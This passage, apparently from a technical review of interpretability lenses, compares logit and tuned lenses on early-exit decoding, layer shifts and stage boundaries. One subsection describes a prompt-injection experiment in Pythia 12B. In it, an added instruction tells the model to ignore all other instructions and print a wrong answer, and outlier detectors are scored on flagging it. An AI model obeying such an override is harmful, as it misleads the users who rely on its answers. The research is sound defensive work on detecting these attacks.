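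| Reading | SmolLM3-3B: settled | SmolLM3-3B: skipped | OLMo3-7B: settled | OLMo3-7B: skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 3% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Jacobian lens | 9% | 0% | 9% | 3% |
| LexFrame[0] | 58% | 23% | 58% | 20% |
| LexFrame[1] | 82% | 45% | 81% | 42% |
| LexFrame[2] | 89% | 53% | 90% | 54% |

Under the logit lens, OLMo3-7B's prediction is settled over the last three or four layers on average, and the threshold skips about one layer. With LexFrame[1], the prediction is settled over about 26 layers and the threshold skips about 13. The threshold is applied without access to the final answer, so it misses nearly half of the layers that could be skipped with LexFrame[1]. With the logit lens and the tuned lens, even stopping as soon as the prediction settled would skip at most 11% of the layers, so the main limit on a lens-based exit in these models is that the answer appears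 late in the lens's readings.

The lenses' confidence is also unreliable. Gu and colleagues measured the average gap between a reading's confidence and how often it predicts the actual next token. The gap is about 2 percentage points for the models' own output, but for the logit lens, averaged over layers, it is 11 points in OLMo3-7B and 63 points in SmolLM3-3B. In SmolLM3-3B, the logit lens's top token matches the model's only 4% of the time, so the 63-point gap must come from high confidence in wrong tokens. A threshold strict enough to exclude those tokens also excludes nearly every correct early reading.

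After "A review of Boulter's performance in The", OLMo3-7B gives "Guardian" a probability of .29 and "Times" .22. LexFrame[1] gives "Times" at layer 12 and "Guardian" from layer 16 onward. The Jacobian lens gives "Guardian" from layer 20, and the logit lens from layer 24. At layer 16, the Jacobian lens gives "Illustrated" and the logit lens gives "orem", a fragment of a word. Gu and colleagues list only every fourth layer, so each change could have come up to three layers earlier.

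An exit rule with a threshold of 0.9 would probably run all 32 layers on this prompt with any of the three readings. The model never gives any token a high probability, since several newspapers could follow "The", and a well-calibrated reading shouldn't either. "Guardian" is settled as the top prediction for at least half the layers, but a threshold on the top probability doesn't detect this. This probably explains much of the difference between settled and skipped layers for LexFrame[1], whose probabilities are nearly as well calibrated as the model's own.

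LexFrame[1] uses all the remaining layers to produce its reading, so it saves no computation, and Gu and colleagues go too far in concluding that it shows how much depth a lens-based exit gives up. A reading of "Guardian" at layer 16 means that the later layers can arrive at the word from the hidden states at that layer, even with less attention, but those later layers may still be needed to compute it. If LexFrame restored all the attention, it would be the full model, and its reading would be settled at every layer even though no layer could be skipped. The settled share of 82% therefore measures how early the answer is determined, not how many layers are unnecessary.

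A threshold on the probabilities of the tuned lens, which the comparison leaves out, might skip more than 4% of the layers.

### Early exit in current models

Exits without added training also save very little in other recent models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, used an oracle that stops at a layer once its similarity to the final layer passes a threshold. They then looked for the largest saving that cost no more than 5 points of accuracy. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics:

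| Model | MMLU: full → early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K: full → early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0% | 53% → 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% |

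On MMLU, Llama2-7B from 2023 skips about one and a half of its 32 layers per token. Llama3-8B from 2024, which also has 32 layers, skips about one layer every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that newer models have fewer redundant layers, but GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest in the table, doesn't fit the trend. Each test also has only 100 prompts, so an accuracy loss of 3 points is a difference of three questions. Other kinds of exit may skip more layers than these figures show. CALM's oracle exits once a layer's top token matches the full model's, which can happen long before the layer resembles the last one.

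The results of Gu and colleagues suggest another explanation for the trend. In both models they tested, the logit lens got worse as training went on. Its agreement with the model's top token fell from 21% to 4% in SmolLM3-3B and from 27% to 15% in OLMo3-7B, while LexFrame[1] stayed at 85% or more at every trained checkpoint. Like the logit lens, the method of Wei and colleagues applies the model's own output matrix to the middle layers. If more training makes those layers harder to read this way, newer models will seem less suited to early exit even if their late layers do no more than those of older models.

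Exits with trained parts do better in theory. *River-LLM* (2026) reports that a pre-trained exit layer gives Llama3.2 1B a theoretical speedup of 3.3 times on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy. This speedup excludes the time needed to decide when to exit and to restore the missing states, and the paper notes that such speedups often disappear in practice.

Measured gains are much smaller. *TIDE* (2026) adds exits to finished models and raised the throughput of DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B and Qwen3 8B by at most 8.1%, although 99% of the generated tokens exited early, so the exits must have come near the last layer or used up much of the time they saved. *FlexEE* (2026) ran up to 1.18 times as fast as a standard implementation of Llama2, with most exits in the deeper layers. The gain was larger when part of the model didn't fit in the graphics processor's memory, because skipping a layer then also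 saves the time to load it. With three quarters of Llama3-8B stored elsewhere, generation was 3.1 times as fast as without early exit. These figures don't measure how much early exit changed the text.

Other methods don't rely on an uncertain exit. *N-vium* (2026) trains a model from scratch to produce tokens at several depths. The model runs the skipped layers later, together with those of future tokens, so it needs no copied states. Speculative decoding drafts several tokens with a model that needs less compute, and the full model then checks them all in one pass. The drafting model can be the early layers of the full one. A confident but wrong draft wastes some time, but the check removes it before it reaches the text.

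## How far the reported layer moves when the lens is changed

In OLMo3-7B, the Jacobian lens showed "Guardian" at layer 20 of 32, while the logit lens showed it at layer 24 for the same prompt. For question pairs in Pythia 12B, changing the lens reversed the sign of the correlation between prediction depth and training time. To measure how much a reported layer depends on the lens, a researcher has to keep the model, the text and the selection rule fixed and change only the lens. Few published experiments do this, and the shifts they imply range from almost nothing to nearly half the model's depth.

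### Both lenses on GPT-2 Small

The most detailed figures are in *Darkness Visible*, which reports how often the top prediction of each lens is the correct next token. They cover 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, numbered from 0:

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 6.0 |
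| 1 | 3.9% | 9.7% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 7.6 |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% | 8.2 |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% | 7.6 |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 6.9 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% | 5.4 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 2.9 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0.0 |

Suppose a researcher reports the first layer at which accuracy passes some level. The effect of the lens then depends heavily on the level:

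| Level | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Layer 5 | Layer 0 | 5 |
| 10% | Layer 6 | Layer 2 | 4 |
| 15% | Layer 7 | Layer 5 | 2 |
| 20% | Layer 8 | Layer 7 | 1 |
| 30% | Layer 10 | Layer 9 | 1 |
| 38% | Layer 11 | Layer 11 | 0 |

A shift of five layers is more than 40% of this model's depth. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, so the lens failing on this model can't explain the shift.

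The obvious explanation for the smaller shifts at higher levels is that the two lenses agree better in later layers. But the difference in accuracy is larger at layer 7 (7.6 points) than at layer 2 (6.7 points). What changes is how fast accuracy rises. Let $\ell_T$ and $\ell_L$ be the layers at which the tuned lens and the logit lens reach the level. At layer $\ell_T$ the logit lens is behind by some gap $g$, and it gains $s$ points per layer on average until it catches up, so

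$$\ell_L - \ell_T = \frac{g(\ell_T)}{s}$$

The equation is exact for curves interpolated between layers and approximate for whole layers. For the 10% level, the gap at layer 2 is 6.7 points and the logit lens gains about 1.7 points per layer from there to layer 6. Dividing the gap by this gain gives a shift of about 4 layers. For the 20% level, the gap at layer 7 is larger, at 7.6 points, but the logit lens gains 5.7 points in the next layer, so the shift is only 1.3 layers. The gap doesn't shrink much until after layer 8, and it must reach zero at the last layer, where both lenses reproduce the model's output.

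Rules that use a fraction of the final value have the same problem. The logit lens passes half of the final accuracy (19.5%) at layer 8, and the tuned lens passes it at layer 7. For a quarter of the final accuracy (9.75%), the layers are 6 and 2. Lowering the fraction to find the start of a change therefore makes the result depend more on the lens.

The largest jump in accuracy is at layer 9 for the logit lens (6.8 points) and at layer 7 for the tuned lens (5.6 points). But the tuned lens also has a jump of 5.5 points at layer 0. If that jump were 0.2 points larger, the rule would select layer 0 instead of layer 7.

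These are shifts in average curves, so the shift for a single token could be larger or smaller. Both lenses are right about 11% of the time at the layers where they pass 10%, but they may be right about different tokens. The earlier layer is not necessarily the better one, because some of the tuned lens's early lead may come from associations its translators learned, such as the one between "Abraham" and "Lincoln".

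### False demonstrations in BLOOM and GPT-Neo

The two lenses can't be compared on some models. Belrose and colleagues repeated the false-demonstration test on BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B using only the tuned lens, because they considered the logit lens's perplexity too high on these models. In their plots for SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, calibrated accuracy with false demonstrations peaked at an early layer at about 40% to 45% in all three models, then fell to chance, about 33%, at the last layer. Halawi and colleagues found a similar pattern, so it isn't limited to models on which the logit lens works.

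The half-gap rule would probably still return a layer for these models under the logit lens. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. If the lens's label probabilities before that layer were noise for both kinds of prompt, the gap between correct and false demonstrations would stay near zero until then, and the critical layer would be 21 or later. The early peak would also be missing. A researcher could conclude that the model never had the right answer and that false labels take effect only near the end, even though the late layer would actually mark where the lens starts to work.

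High perplexity doesn't prove that this would happen, because calibrated accuracy only compares a label's probability across prompts. Suppose a lens gives a label a probability of .0002 when it is correct and .0001 when it isn't. The lens would have very high perplexity and rank other words above the label, but its calibrated accuracy would be perfect. Running the logit lens on the same SICK prompts would show how much of the early peak it misses.

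In their perplexity tests on the GPT-Neo family, Belrose and colleagues included the model's last layer in both lenses. If they did the same for SICK, a reading from an early layer also passes through the last layer, whose attention heads can bring in information from the demonstrations. The peak would then show what can be predicted from the early state after the last layer's extra computation.

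### Few-shot answers in looped and grown models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, applied both lenses to depth-grown and looped models. A depth-grown model starts training with four layers and repeatedly copies its middle four until it reaches full depth, after which the copies continue to train separately. A looped model runs the same block of layers more than once for each token. They compared both types with ordinary models at three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

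Kapl and colleagues used 19 tasks, with ten correct demonstrations per prompt and 100 questions per task. At each depth, they generated answers of up to five tokens by running only the layers up to that point and decoding the output with one of the lenses. They scored the answers by word overlap with the correct ones. They plot the results as curves and don't state how many layers apart the two lenses' results are.

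Kapl and colleagues' design is still useful because it includes two checks that rule out code errors, a common source of false shifts. A lens with its translators at zero should reproduce the logit lens, and stopping after the last layer should reproduce the full model. A difference between the curves therefore comes from the learned maps. Such a check would have helped in Billa's comparison, where the logit lens didn't match the model at the last layer.

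The scoring method probably makes the choice of lens matter more. An answer counts only if its tokens rank first in the whole vocabulary, and a wrong first token can also make later tokens wrong. All the models use the same matrix for input and output, so the logit lens may return the input token in early layers. Its score could therefore stay near zero at layers where it already ranks the right answer above the alternatives.

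In a looped model, two layer numbers can refer to the same weights. The largest one runs 10 layers, then a block of 8 layers twice, then another 10, for a depth of 36 with 28 distinct layers. Counting from 1, layers 11 to 18 run again as layers 19 to 26, so a prediction that appears at layer 20 follows a step with the same weights as layer 12. The tuned lens has separate translators for the two passes, while the logit lens decodes both in the same way. If the hidden states are in different coordinates on the second pass, only the tuned lens can correct for the difference.

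Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each type at each size, so a small difference in depth between, say, a looped and an ordinary model could come from chance in training even if both lenses show it.

### Two comparisons with little difference

The choice of lens made no clear difference in *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether an open model can explain the behaviour of a closed one. In five open models, the team deleted one sentence at a time from BoolQ prompts, which ask yes-or-no questions about short passages, and recorded how much each deletion changed the log-odds of "true" over "false". They then used the squared correlation $r^2$ to measure how well the changes in one model matched those in another.

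With the logit lens, $r^2$ stayed at about .08 or lower for the first 55% of the depth, rose sharply between 55% and 70%, and reached about .40 at the end. Chlenski and colleagues then trained tuned lenses on other BoolQ prompts and compared them with the logit lens on 100 held-out prompts containing 569 sentences. They concluded that the choice of lens didn't seem to affect the results significantly.

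Part of the reason is the measure they used. Let $v$ be the difference between the unembedding's vectors for "true" and "false", and $\sigma_\ell$ the size by which the final normalization divides. The tuned lens reads the log-odds $m_\ell$, and deleting a sentence changes the hidden state by $\Delta h_\ell$:

$$m_\ell = \frac{(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\cdot v}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad \Delta m_\ell \approx \frac{(A_\ell\,\Delta h_\ell)\cdot v}{\sigma_\ell}$$

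The learned offset $b_\ell$ cancels out of the change, assuming that $\sigma_\ell$ hardly changes. Chlenski and colleagues found that, at the last layer, the change in $\sigma_\ell$ had only 6% to 16% as much effect as the direct change. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reading from one model leaves $r^2$ the same. A constant bias in the logit lens therefore has little effect on this comparison, however large it is, and only a difference in coordinates can matter much.

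Defining settling by how close the whole distribution is to the final one would probably have shown a shift in the same models. Under the logit lens, the distribution over the whole vocabulary came within 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) of the final one only in the last one to three layers. Training a tuned lens minimizes this divergence, so the tuned lens would probably reach that threshold in earlier layers.

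The check was also too small to rule out a moderate shift. Chlenski and colleagues call it exploratory because they used one random seed, measured only some of the depths and gave different models different amounts of lens training. A shift smaller than the distance between two measured depths could go unnoticed. Their main analysis used 2,105 sentences and had confidence intervals of up to ±0.05. With 569 sentences, the intervals should be about twice as wide, up to roughly ±0.10, which is large compared with a final agreement of 0.40.

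A second near-tie comes from Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, who used lens readings to predict whether a model's answer to a trivia question was correct. They gave a classifier several quantities from every layer at once, including the entropy of the lens's distribution and the rank of the token that the model produced. These are its accuracies on TriviaQA:

| Model | Always guessing the more common outcome | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
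|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.9% | 78.2% | 77.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.1% | 77.6% | 77.5% |

The test set has about 1,300 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, well above the differences between lenses. But the classifier is a random forest, which splits each quantity at a learned threshold, so it can compensate for a distorted lens. If the logit lens overstates the entropy at some layer by a constant amount, training sets the threshold higher. If an answer appears two layers later under one lens, training can pick the later layer. The similar accuracies suggest that both lenses carry similar information about correctness over the whole trajectory, but they give no reason to expect the lenses to place an event at the same layer.

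### Prompt injections in Pythia 12B

A detector can't compensate in this way without examples of what to look for. Belrose and colleagues tested this kind of detection on prompt injections in Pythia 12B. They added an instruction to nine multiple-choice tasks, telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For every prompt, they recorded the log-probability of each answer option at each layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the trajectories of normal prompts only and tested whether the detectors gave higher scores to prompts with an injection.

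The local outlier factor compares how closely a trajectory is surrounded by others with how closely its neighbours are. An isolation forest splits the data at random, one quantity at a time, and counts how few splits it takes to separate a trajectory from the rest. As a baseline, the team used the whole hidden state at the middle layer and measured its distance from the hidden states of normal prompts. The score is the probability that an injected prompt looks more unusual than a normal one, so .50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect:

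| Task | Outlier factor: tuned lens | Outlier factor: logit lens | Isolation forest: tuned lens | Isolation forest: logit lens | One-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | .73 | .59 | .59 | .53 | .73 |
| ARC-Challenge | .81 | .80 | .71 | .73 | .57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | .61 | .99 | .89 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | .68 | .55 | .74 | .68 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | .98 | .95 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | .68 | .99 | .93 | 1.00 |
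| QQP | 1.00 | .79 | 1.00 | .90 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | .64 | .70 | .62 | .75 | .75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | .61 | 1.00 | .78 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens does better than the logit lens in 14 of the 18 comparisons and ties in one. The logit lens does better on SciQ with both detectors and on ARC-Challenge with the isolation forest. The largest differences are on BoolQ and SST-2 with the local outlier factor, where the tuned lens separates the prompts perfectly while the logit lens scores .61.

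The choice of lens matters more with the local outlier factor, where the tuned lens leads by an average of .17 over the nine tasks, than with the isolation forest, where it leads by .05. This is probably because the local outlier factor measures distances over all layers together, so a few layers with large random swings can hide a clear signal in the others. The isolation forest uses one quantity per split, so these swings affect it less.

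The one-layer baseline reaches 1.00 on six tasks, including SST-2, without using any lens, so the hidden state already contains the information needed to recognize the injection by mid-depth. For a task with two answers, the trajectory keeps only one number per layer out of several thousand, and with the logit lens that number is often too distorted for an outlier detector to use. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because every injected prompt contains nearly the same extra sentence. Without a control that adds a harmless sentence, it isn't clear whether the detectors respond to the attack or just to unfamiliar text.

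### When a change of lens matters most

According to the equation for the shift, changing the lens moves the reported layer most when the lenses differ a lot or when accuracy rises slowly. In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the tuned lens is well ahead and the logit lens gains only about a point per layer. A low threshold is therefore risky there, even though the logit lens suits this model. Strong drift widens the gap between the lenses and can make a much later layer unreliable, which is probably part of the problem in GPT-Neo. Measures that ignore constant offsets, such as calibrated accuracy or the correlation on BoolQ, remove one cause of the shift but not the difference in coordinates.

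The choice of lens can change the measured difference between two groups of prompts, even if the researcher uses the same lens for both. Suppose the tuned lens places the answer at layer 2 for easy questions and layer 7 for hard ones. With the shifts at the 10% and 20% levels in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens would place it at layers 6 and 8, reducing the difference from five layers to two.

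## Stage boundaries tested by a second lens and by intervention

Researchers also use lens curves to divide a model's layers into stages. If a curve is flat over the early layers and then rises steeply, the bend suggests that the model starts to do something different there, so researchers treat it as a boundary and name the layers on either side. But a curve can also bend because the lens starts to work at that depth.

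*Darkness Visible* divides GPT-2 Small into an early scaffold phase and a later decision phase. Under the tuned lens, next-token accuracy rises by 1.5 points per layer in the first phase and by 5.3 in the second. The paper's accuracies for both lenses give these average gains per layer, with the 12 layers numbered from 0:

| Layers | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 1–4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
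| 5–6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 7–9 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| 10–11 | 4.8 | 2.1 |

Both lenses show accuracy rising faster after layer 4, so this boundary doesn't depend on the choice of lens. The slowdown after layer 9 is much sharper under the tuned lens. A researcher who used only that lens might add a third stage, in which the model only refines its answer, but the logit lens gives little reason to add one. Agreement between the two lenses is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because both end in the same unembedding.

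### A lens that starts to read late

Suppose a model with 12 layers builds up evidence for its answer at a steady rate, so that the evidence after layer $\ell$ is $x_\ell = \ell$. It stores this evidence in a form that the unembedding can't decode at first. With $c_\ell$ for the share that the unembedding can decode, the lens reading is

$$r_\ell = c_\ell\, x_\ell$$

If $c_\ell$ is zero up to layer 6 and then .2, .4, .6, .8, 1 and 1, the lens gives zero for six layers, followed by 1.4, 3.2, 5.4, 8, 11 and 12. The curve bends sharply at layer 7 because the evidence changes form there, although it grows by the same amount at every layer. A researcher who concluded from the bend that the model starts working on the answer at layer 7 would place the start six layers too late.

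Billa found curves of this shape in several models. The logit lens's accuracy was zero for more than half the depth of Gemma-2-2B and for the first 70% to 80% of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The recurrent models Mamba and RWKV showed the same late rise. Billa then trained a small nonlinear network for each layer to adjust the hidden state before the usual unembedding. For sequences such as the days of the week, this network gave the right token 91% of the time at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, where the logit lens was never right. The tuned lens, which shows answers a few layers before the logit lens, puts the boundary at a different depth from either.

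The earliest boundary is not the most accurate. On geography questions, the trained network reached 100% accuracy at its best layer, while Gemma reached 60.1%. Billa trained the network on the correct answers, so it evidently learned to extract answers that Gemma doesn't give.

A second lens or a trained probe can confirm that the hidden state contains enough information for some readout to produce the answer. Replacing or removing that information can confirm that the model uses it, if the output changes to match. Steering shows only that a change at that layer can alter the output, even if the model never makes such a change itself.

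*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* locates a boundary without a lens, by comparing what each layer adds with the residual stream it adds to. In the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families, layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first, with a clear transition between the halves. The residual stream usually grows with depth, which alone makes later additions look smaller. But skipping layers in the second half also had a much smaller effect, and that test doesn't depend on relative size. The skipping test confirms a boundary in influence but doesn't show what the layers on either side do.

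### Frequent tokens in the first layers

Gupta and colleagues describe the layers as making a guess and then refining it, an idea that goes back to *interpreting GPT*. To measure this, they ranked each model's vocabulary by frequency in English Wikipedia and applied the tuned lens to Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% at the last layer. Later layers replaced almost 80% of the frequent tokens that ranked top at the first layer.

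The pattern was similar in GPT2-XL, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Gupta and colleagues attribute it to a lack of information in the first layers, which makes a common token the best prediction. At that point, attention has gathered little of the context, and the computation hasn't reached the middle MLPs, where they locate the model's factual knowledge.

The frequent-token stage disappears under the logit lens, where most top predictions in the early layers are outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure on early layers. There are tens of thousands of rarer tokens, so an arbitrary prediction will usually be one of them. This is a convincing reason not to believe in a rare-token stage, but the evidence for the frequent-token stage still comes from a single lens.

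The tuned lens could produce such a stage through its training. Suppose that the hidden state at some layer told the lens nothing about the next token, so that the lens had to give the same distribution $q$ for every input. Write $p_x$ for the model's final distribution on input $x$ and $\bar p$ for the average of these distributions over all inputs. The training loss then splits into two parts:

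$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_x \,\|\, \bar p)\big] + D_{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, q)$$

Only the second part depends on the lens, and it is zero when $q = \bar p$. Training therefore pushes an uninformed lens towards the model's average output, in which common tokens have the highest probabilities. The learned vector $b_\ell$ could produce most of this distribution independently of the hidden state. The frequencies would then come from the lens, and the model might not be guessing.

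Counting top predictions exaggerates the effect. Suppose "the" has an average probability of 6%, more than any other token, and the ten most frequent tokens together have 30%. A lens that always returned these averages would rank "the" first for every passage, so all of its top predictions would be frequent tokens, even though it gave those ten tokens only 30% of the probability.

Gupta and colleagues offer three replies to the concern that the tuned lens is biased. First, at each layer they checked, the tuned lens gave frequent tokens about the same average probability as the model's final output did, while the logit lens gave them far too little in the early layers. They conclude that the tuned lens doesn't favour frequent tokens. But an uninformed lens would pass this check perfectly, because training moves it towards those averages.

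They next argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, since every translator is trained with the same loss, whereas frequent tokens dominate only in the early layers. But the objection also predicts this pattern, because a translator relies on token frequencies only to the extent that its hidden states are uninformative, and later states contain more of the context.

The third reply is an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues retrained the tuned lens after dividing the contribution of "the" to the loss by 1,000. The word makes up 4% to 5% of the corpus, and the change was meant to give it the influence of a token ranked between 101 and 1,000 in frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues take this as proof that the early hidden states really contain frequent tokens.

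The experiment rules out only the explanation that "the" ranks high solely because its own share of the loss is large. The other nine of the ten most frequent tokens kept their full weight, and a translator has no separate setting for each token, since the unembedding stays fixed. If the unembedding has similar vectors for frequent words, training that raises "a" and "of" will also raise "the".

The size of the cut supports this reading. If the lens could set each token's probability freely, reducing the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000 would reduce its probability by roughly the same factor, and it would almost never rank first. Since "the" still ranked first, its score must depend heavily on what the lens learned from other tokens. Reducing the weights of all ten tokens at once would be a better test. Another would be to train a lens on hidden states paired with the outputs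 of unrelated passages, so that it could learn only average frequencies. Any difference between that lens and the ordinary one would have to come from the hidden states.

The published figures show that the first-layer readings aren't a pure fallback. A little over 20% of the frequent-token predictions remain the top prediction at the last layer. If the lens returned "the" for every passage, the model's final prediction would have to be "the" for about a fifth of passages. That is unlikely, because the ten most frequent tokens account for only a third of the final predictions. The lens must be returning different frequent tokens for different passages, with some success.

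The token the model has just read probably explains much of this success. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) studied bigram predictions, which use only the current token to predict the next. They fitted a linear map from the model's input vectors, before any layer had run, to outputs that give bigram predictions. The map's surprisal (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) correlated with that of a true bigram model at 0.936 for Pythia 1B and 0.921 for a retrained GPT-2 Small, but only 0.615 for Pythia 160M.

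In two of the three models, a linear map can produce plausible predictions from a vector that the model hasn't yet processed. Chang and Bergen conclude that the tuned lens may be too strong a probe, showing intermediate predictions that the model never makes, while the logit lens is too weak and misses many real ones. They fitted their map to bigram outputs, whereas a tuned lens is fitted to the model's own output, so the correlations show what a linear map can do rather than what a trained tuned lens does.

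Chang and Bergen also found evidence that the model itself depends on bigram computation. They searched for the smallest set of parameters that still produces bigram predictions when all other layer parameters, except those for normalization, are set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the token embeddings were enough to reach a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions. Most of these parameters were in MLPs, and the first layer's MLP had the most. Removing this set from the full model damaged its predictions about as much as removing a slightly larger set chosen to preserve the model's performance. Removing random parameters in the same proportions had almost no effect.

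After the removal, the model generated a single frequent token over and over. This output came directly from the model, not through a lens, so it gives some support to the idea that models fall back on common words when they lack information. But the removal also changes every later layer's input, so the result doesn't show that an intact model passes through such a state.

The first layer seems to be a different kind of boundary. Chang and Bergen fitted linear maps from each layer's hidden states back to the input vectors and forward to the final hidden states, and measured how much each map rotates them. Across the first layer of GPT-2 Large, the median rotation back to the input rose from 0 to 56.2 degrees, while the rotation forward to the output fell from 70.5 to 46.3. The states therefore change quickly from a form suited to the current token to one closer to the next. They don't claim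 that the model makes a bigram prediction at this point, and the frequent-token readings don't show that it makes a guess either. Showing that later layers refine a guess would require changing the early prediction while leaving the rest of the state intact, then checking whether the output changes with it.

### Collecting the options and choosing one

Gupta and colleagues find a second boundary when a model must choose from a fixed list of answers. They used four tasks, with four demonstrations in each prompt. The tasks included MMLU, whose questions have the options A to D, and SST, a sentiment task with the labels "positive" and "negative". Under the tuned lens, the average rank of the options improved greatly in the first half of the layers, until the options occupied the top ranks. Their order kept changing in the second half. They call the first phase option collection and the second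 option reasoning.

The lens gives better evidence for the first phase than for the second. A tuned lens that defaulted to word frequencies would rank common words above the four answer letters, so the options' rise in rank must reflect the prompt. In the later layers, though, Pythia-6.9B's readings show a preference for A on MMLU and, on average, for "positive" on SST until the last layer. A constant preference for one label could come from the lens as easily as from the model comparing the answers.

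Gupta and colleagues tested the boundary between the phases without a lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on an SST prompt and saved the hidden state at the position just before the answer. They then inserted this state at the same layer of an MMLU run, let the remaining layers finish, and recorded whether the model answered with a letter, a sentiment label or something else.

After a patch at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the MMLU letters, because the later layers could collect the options again from the MMLU prompt. After a patch at a layer past the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative". Neither was an option in the prompt, so the label must have come from the patched state. This confirms that from that depth on, the model uses the list of possible answers in the state at the last position and no longer replaces it with the list in the prompt.

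The tuned lens and patching gave matching transition layers in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, where words outside the list of options held some of the top ranks, the tuned lens placed the transition layer too late. The patching result is more reliable there because it depends on the model's answers rather than on the lens's top words.

Patching doesn't confirm that the model chooses only in the second phase. Gupta and colleagues counted both sentiment labels as the same outcome, so a state that already contained the final choice would give the same result as one that contained only the two options. Patching between two SST prompts with different correct answers could separate these cases. If the model collects the options first and chooses later, then over some range of layers, patching a state from an SST run into an MMLU run should produce a sentiment label, but patching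 it into the other SST run should leave that run's original answer unchanged.

### Steering and the last layer

Steering experiments test lens readings by checking whether the layers they identify influence the model's output. In Billa's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens was better than the tuned lens at identifying layers for steering. It missed the best layer only on geography, where it pointed to the last layer. If the last layer is excluded, as in another of Billa's comparisons, the logit lens identifies the best layer for geography too. The exclusion might also help the tuned lens, which pointed to the last layer for arithmetic.

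But a researcher could have done nearly as well without any lens by always steering at layer 24, the second-to-last, which gives at least 92% of the best effect on four of the tasks and 79% on geography. The useful steering layers in this model are all near the end, so a method that picks late layers will score well. Lens accuracy and the steering effect both rise with depth. When Billa controlled for depth, the correlation between them fell to 0.51 over all tasks and layers, and on geography alone it was no longer statistically reliable.

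The connection between the logit lens and steering also follows partly from how both work. If a researcher adds a vector $d$ to the hidden state and the later layers add nothing in response, the output is approximately the old one plus the reading of $d$ through the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + d) \approx \mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) + \mathrm{LogitLens}(d)$$

Billa uses this approximation to explain why the logit lens works, but it also limits what the experiment shows. Near the end of the model, adding a vector that the unembedding decodes as "Paris" will make "Paris" more likely whether or not the model uses that layer to select a city. When Billa steered Gemma from London to Paris at layer 22, the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" became "the heart of Paris, France". The same procedure at layer 13 changed nothing. This shows that the layer-22 vector influences the output,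 but not that the model itself recalls the city at layer 22.

Comparing lenses can also reveal a false boundary. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, accuracy on geography at layer 27 was 57.6% with the tuned lens and 0.2% with the logit lens. The information was therefore still present at the last layer, though the logit lens result alone could suggest that this layer discards the answer. Billa attributes the logit lens's low accuracy to a mismatch between the hidden state and the final normalization.

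That explanation is doubtful, because the logit lens should match the model exactly at the last layer. Normalizing the state twice could cause such a drop, an easy mistake because some software returns the last hidden state already normalized. The tuned lens's translator could learn to correct much of the resulting error, so the tuned lens shows that the drop is false but not why it occurs. It did not remove the similar drop in Gemma, so a second lens can't be relied on to expose every false drop.

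### Swapping the task at layer 8

Steering near the output pushes the model towards one word. Other interventions, which work at quite different layers, change which task the model performs. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct prompts with five demonstrations of a simple task. One task was to repeat a word ("cat cat"), and another was to write it in capitals ("CAT").

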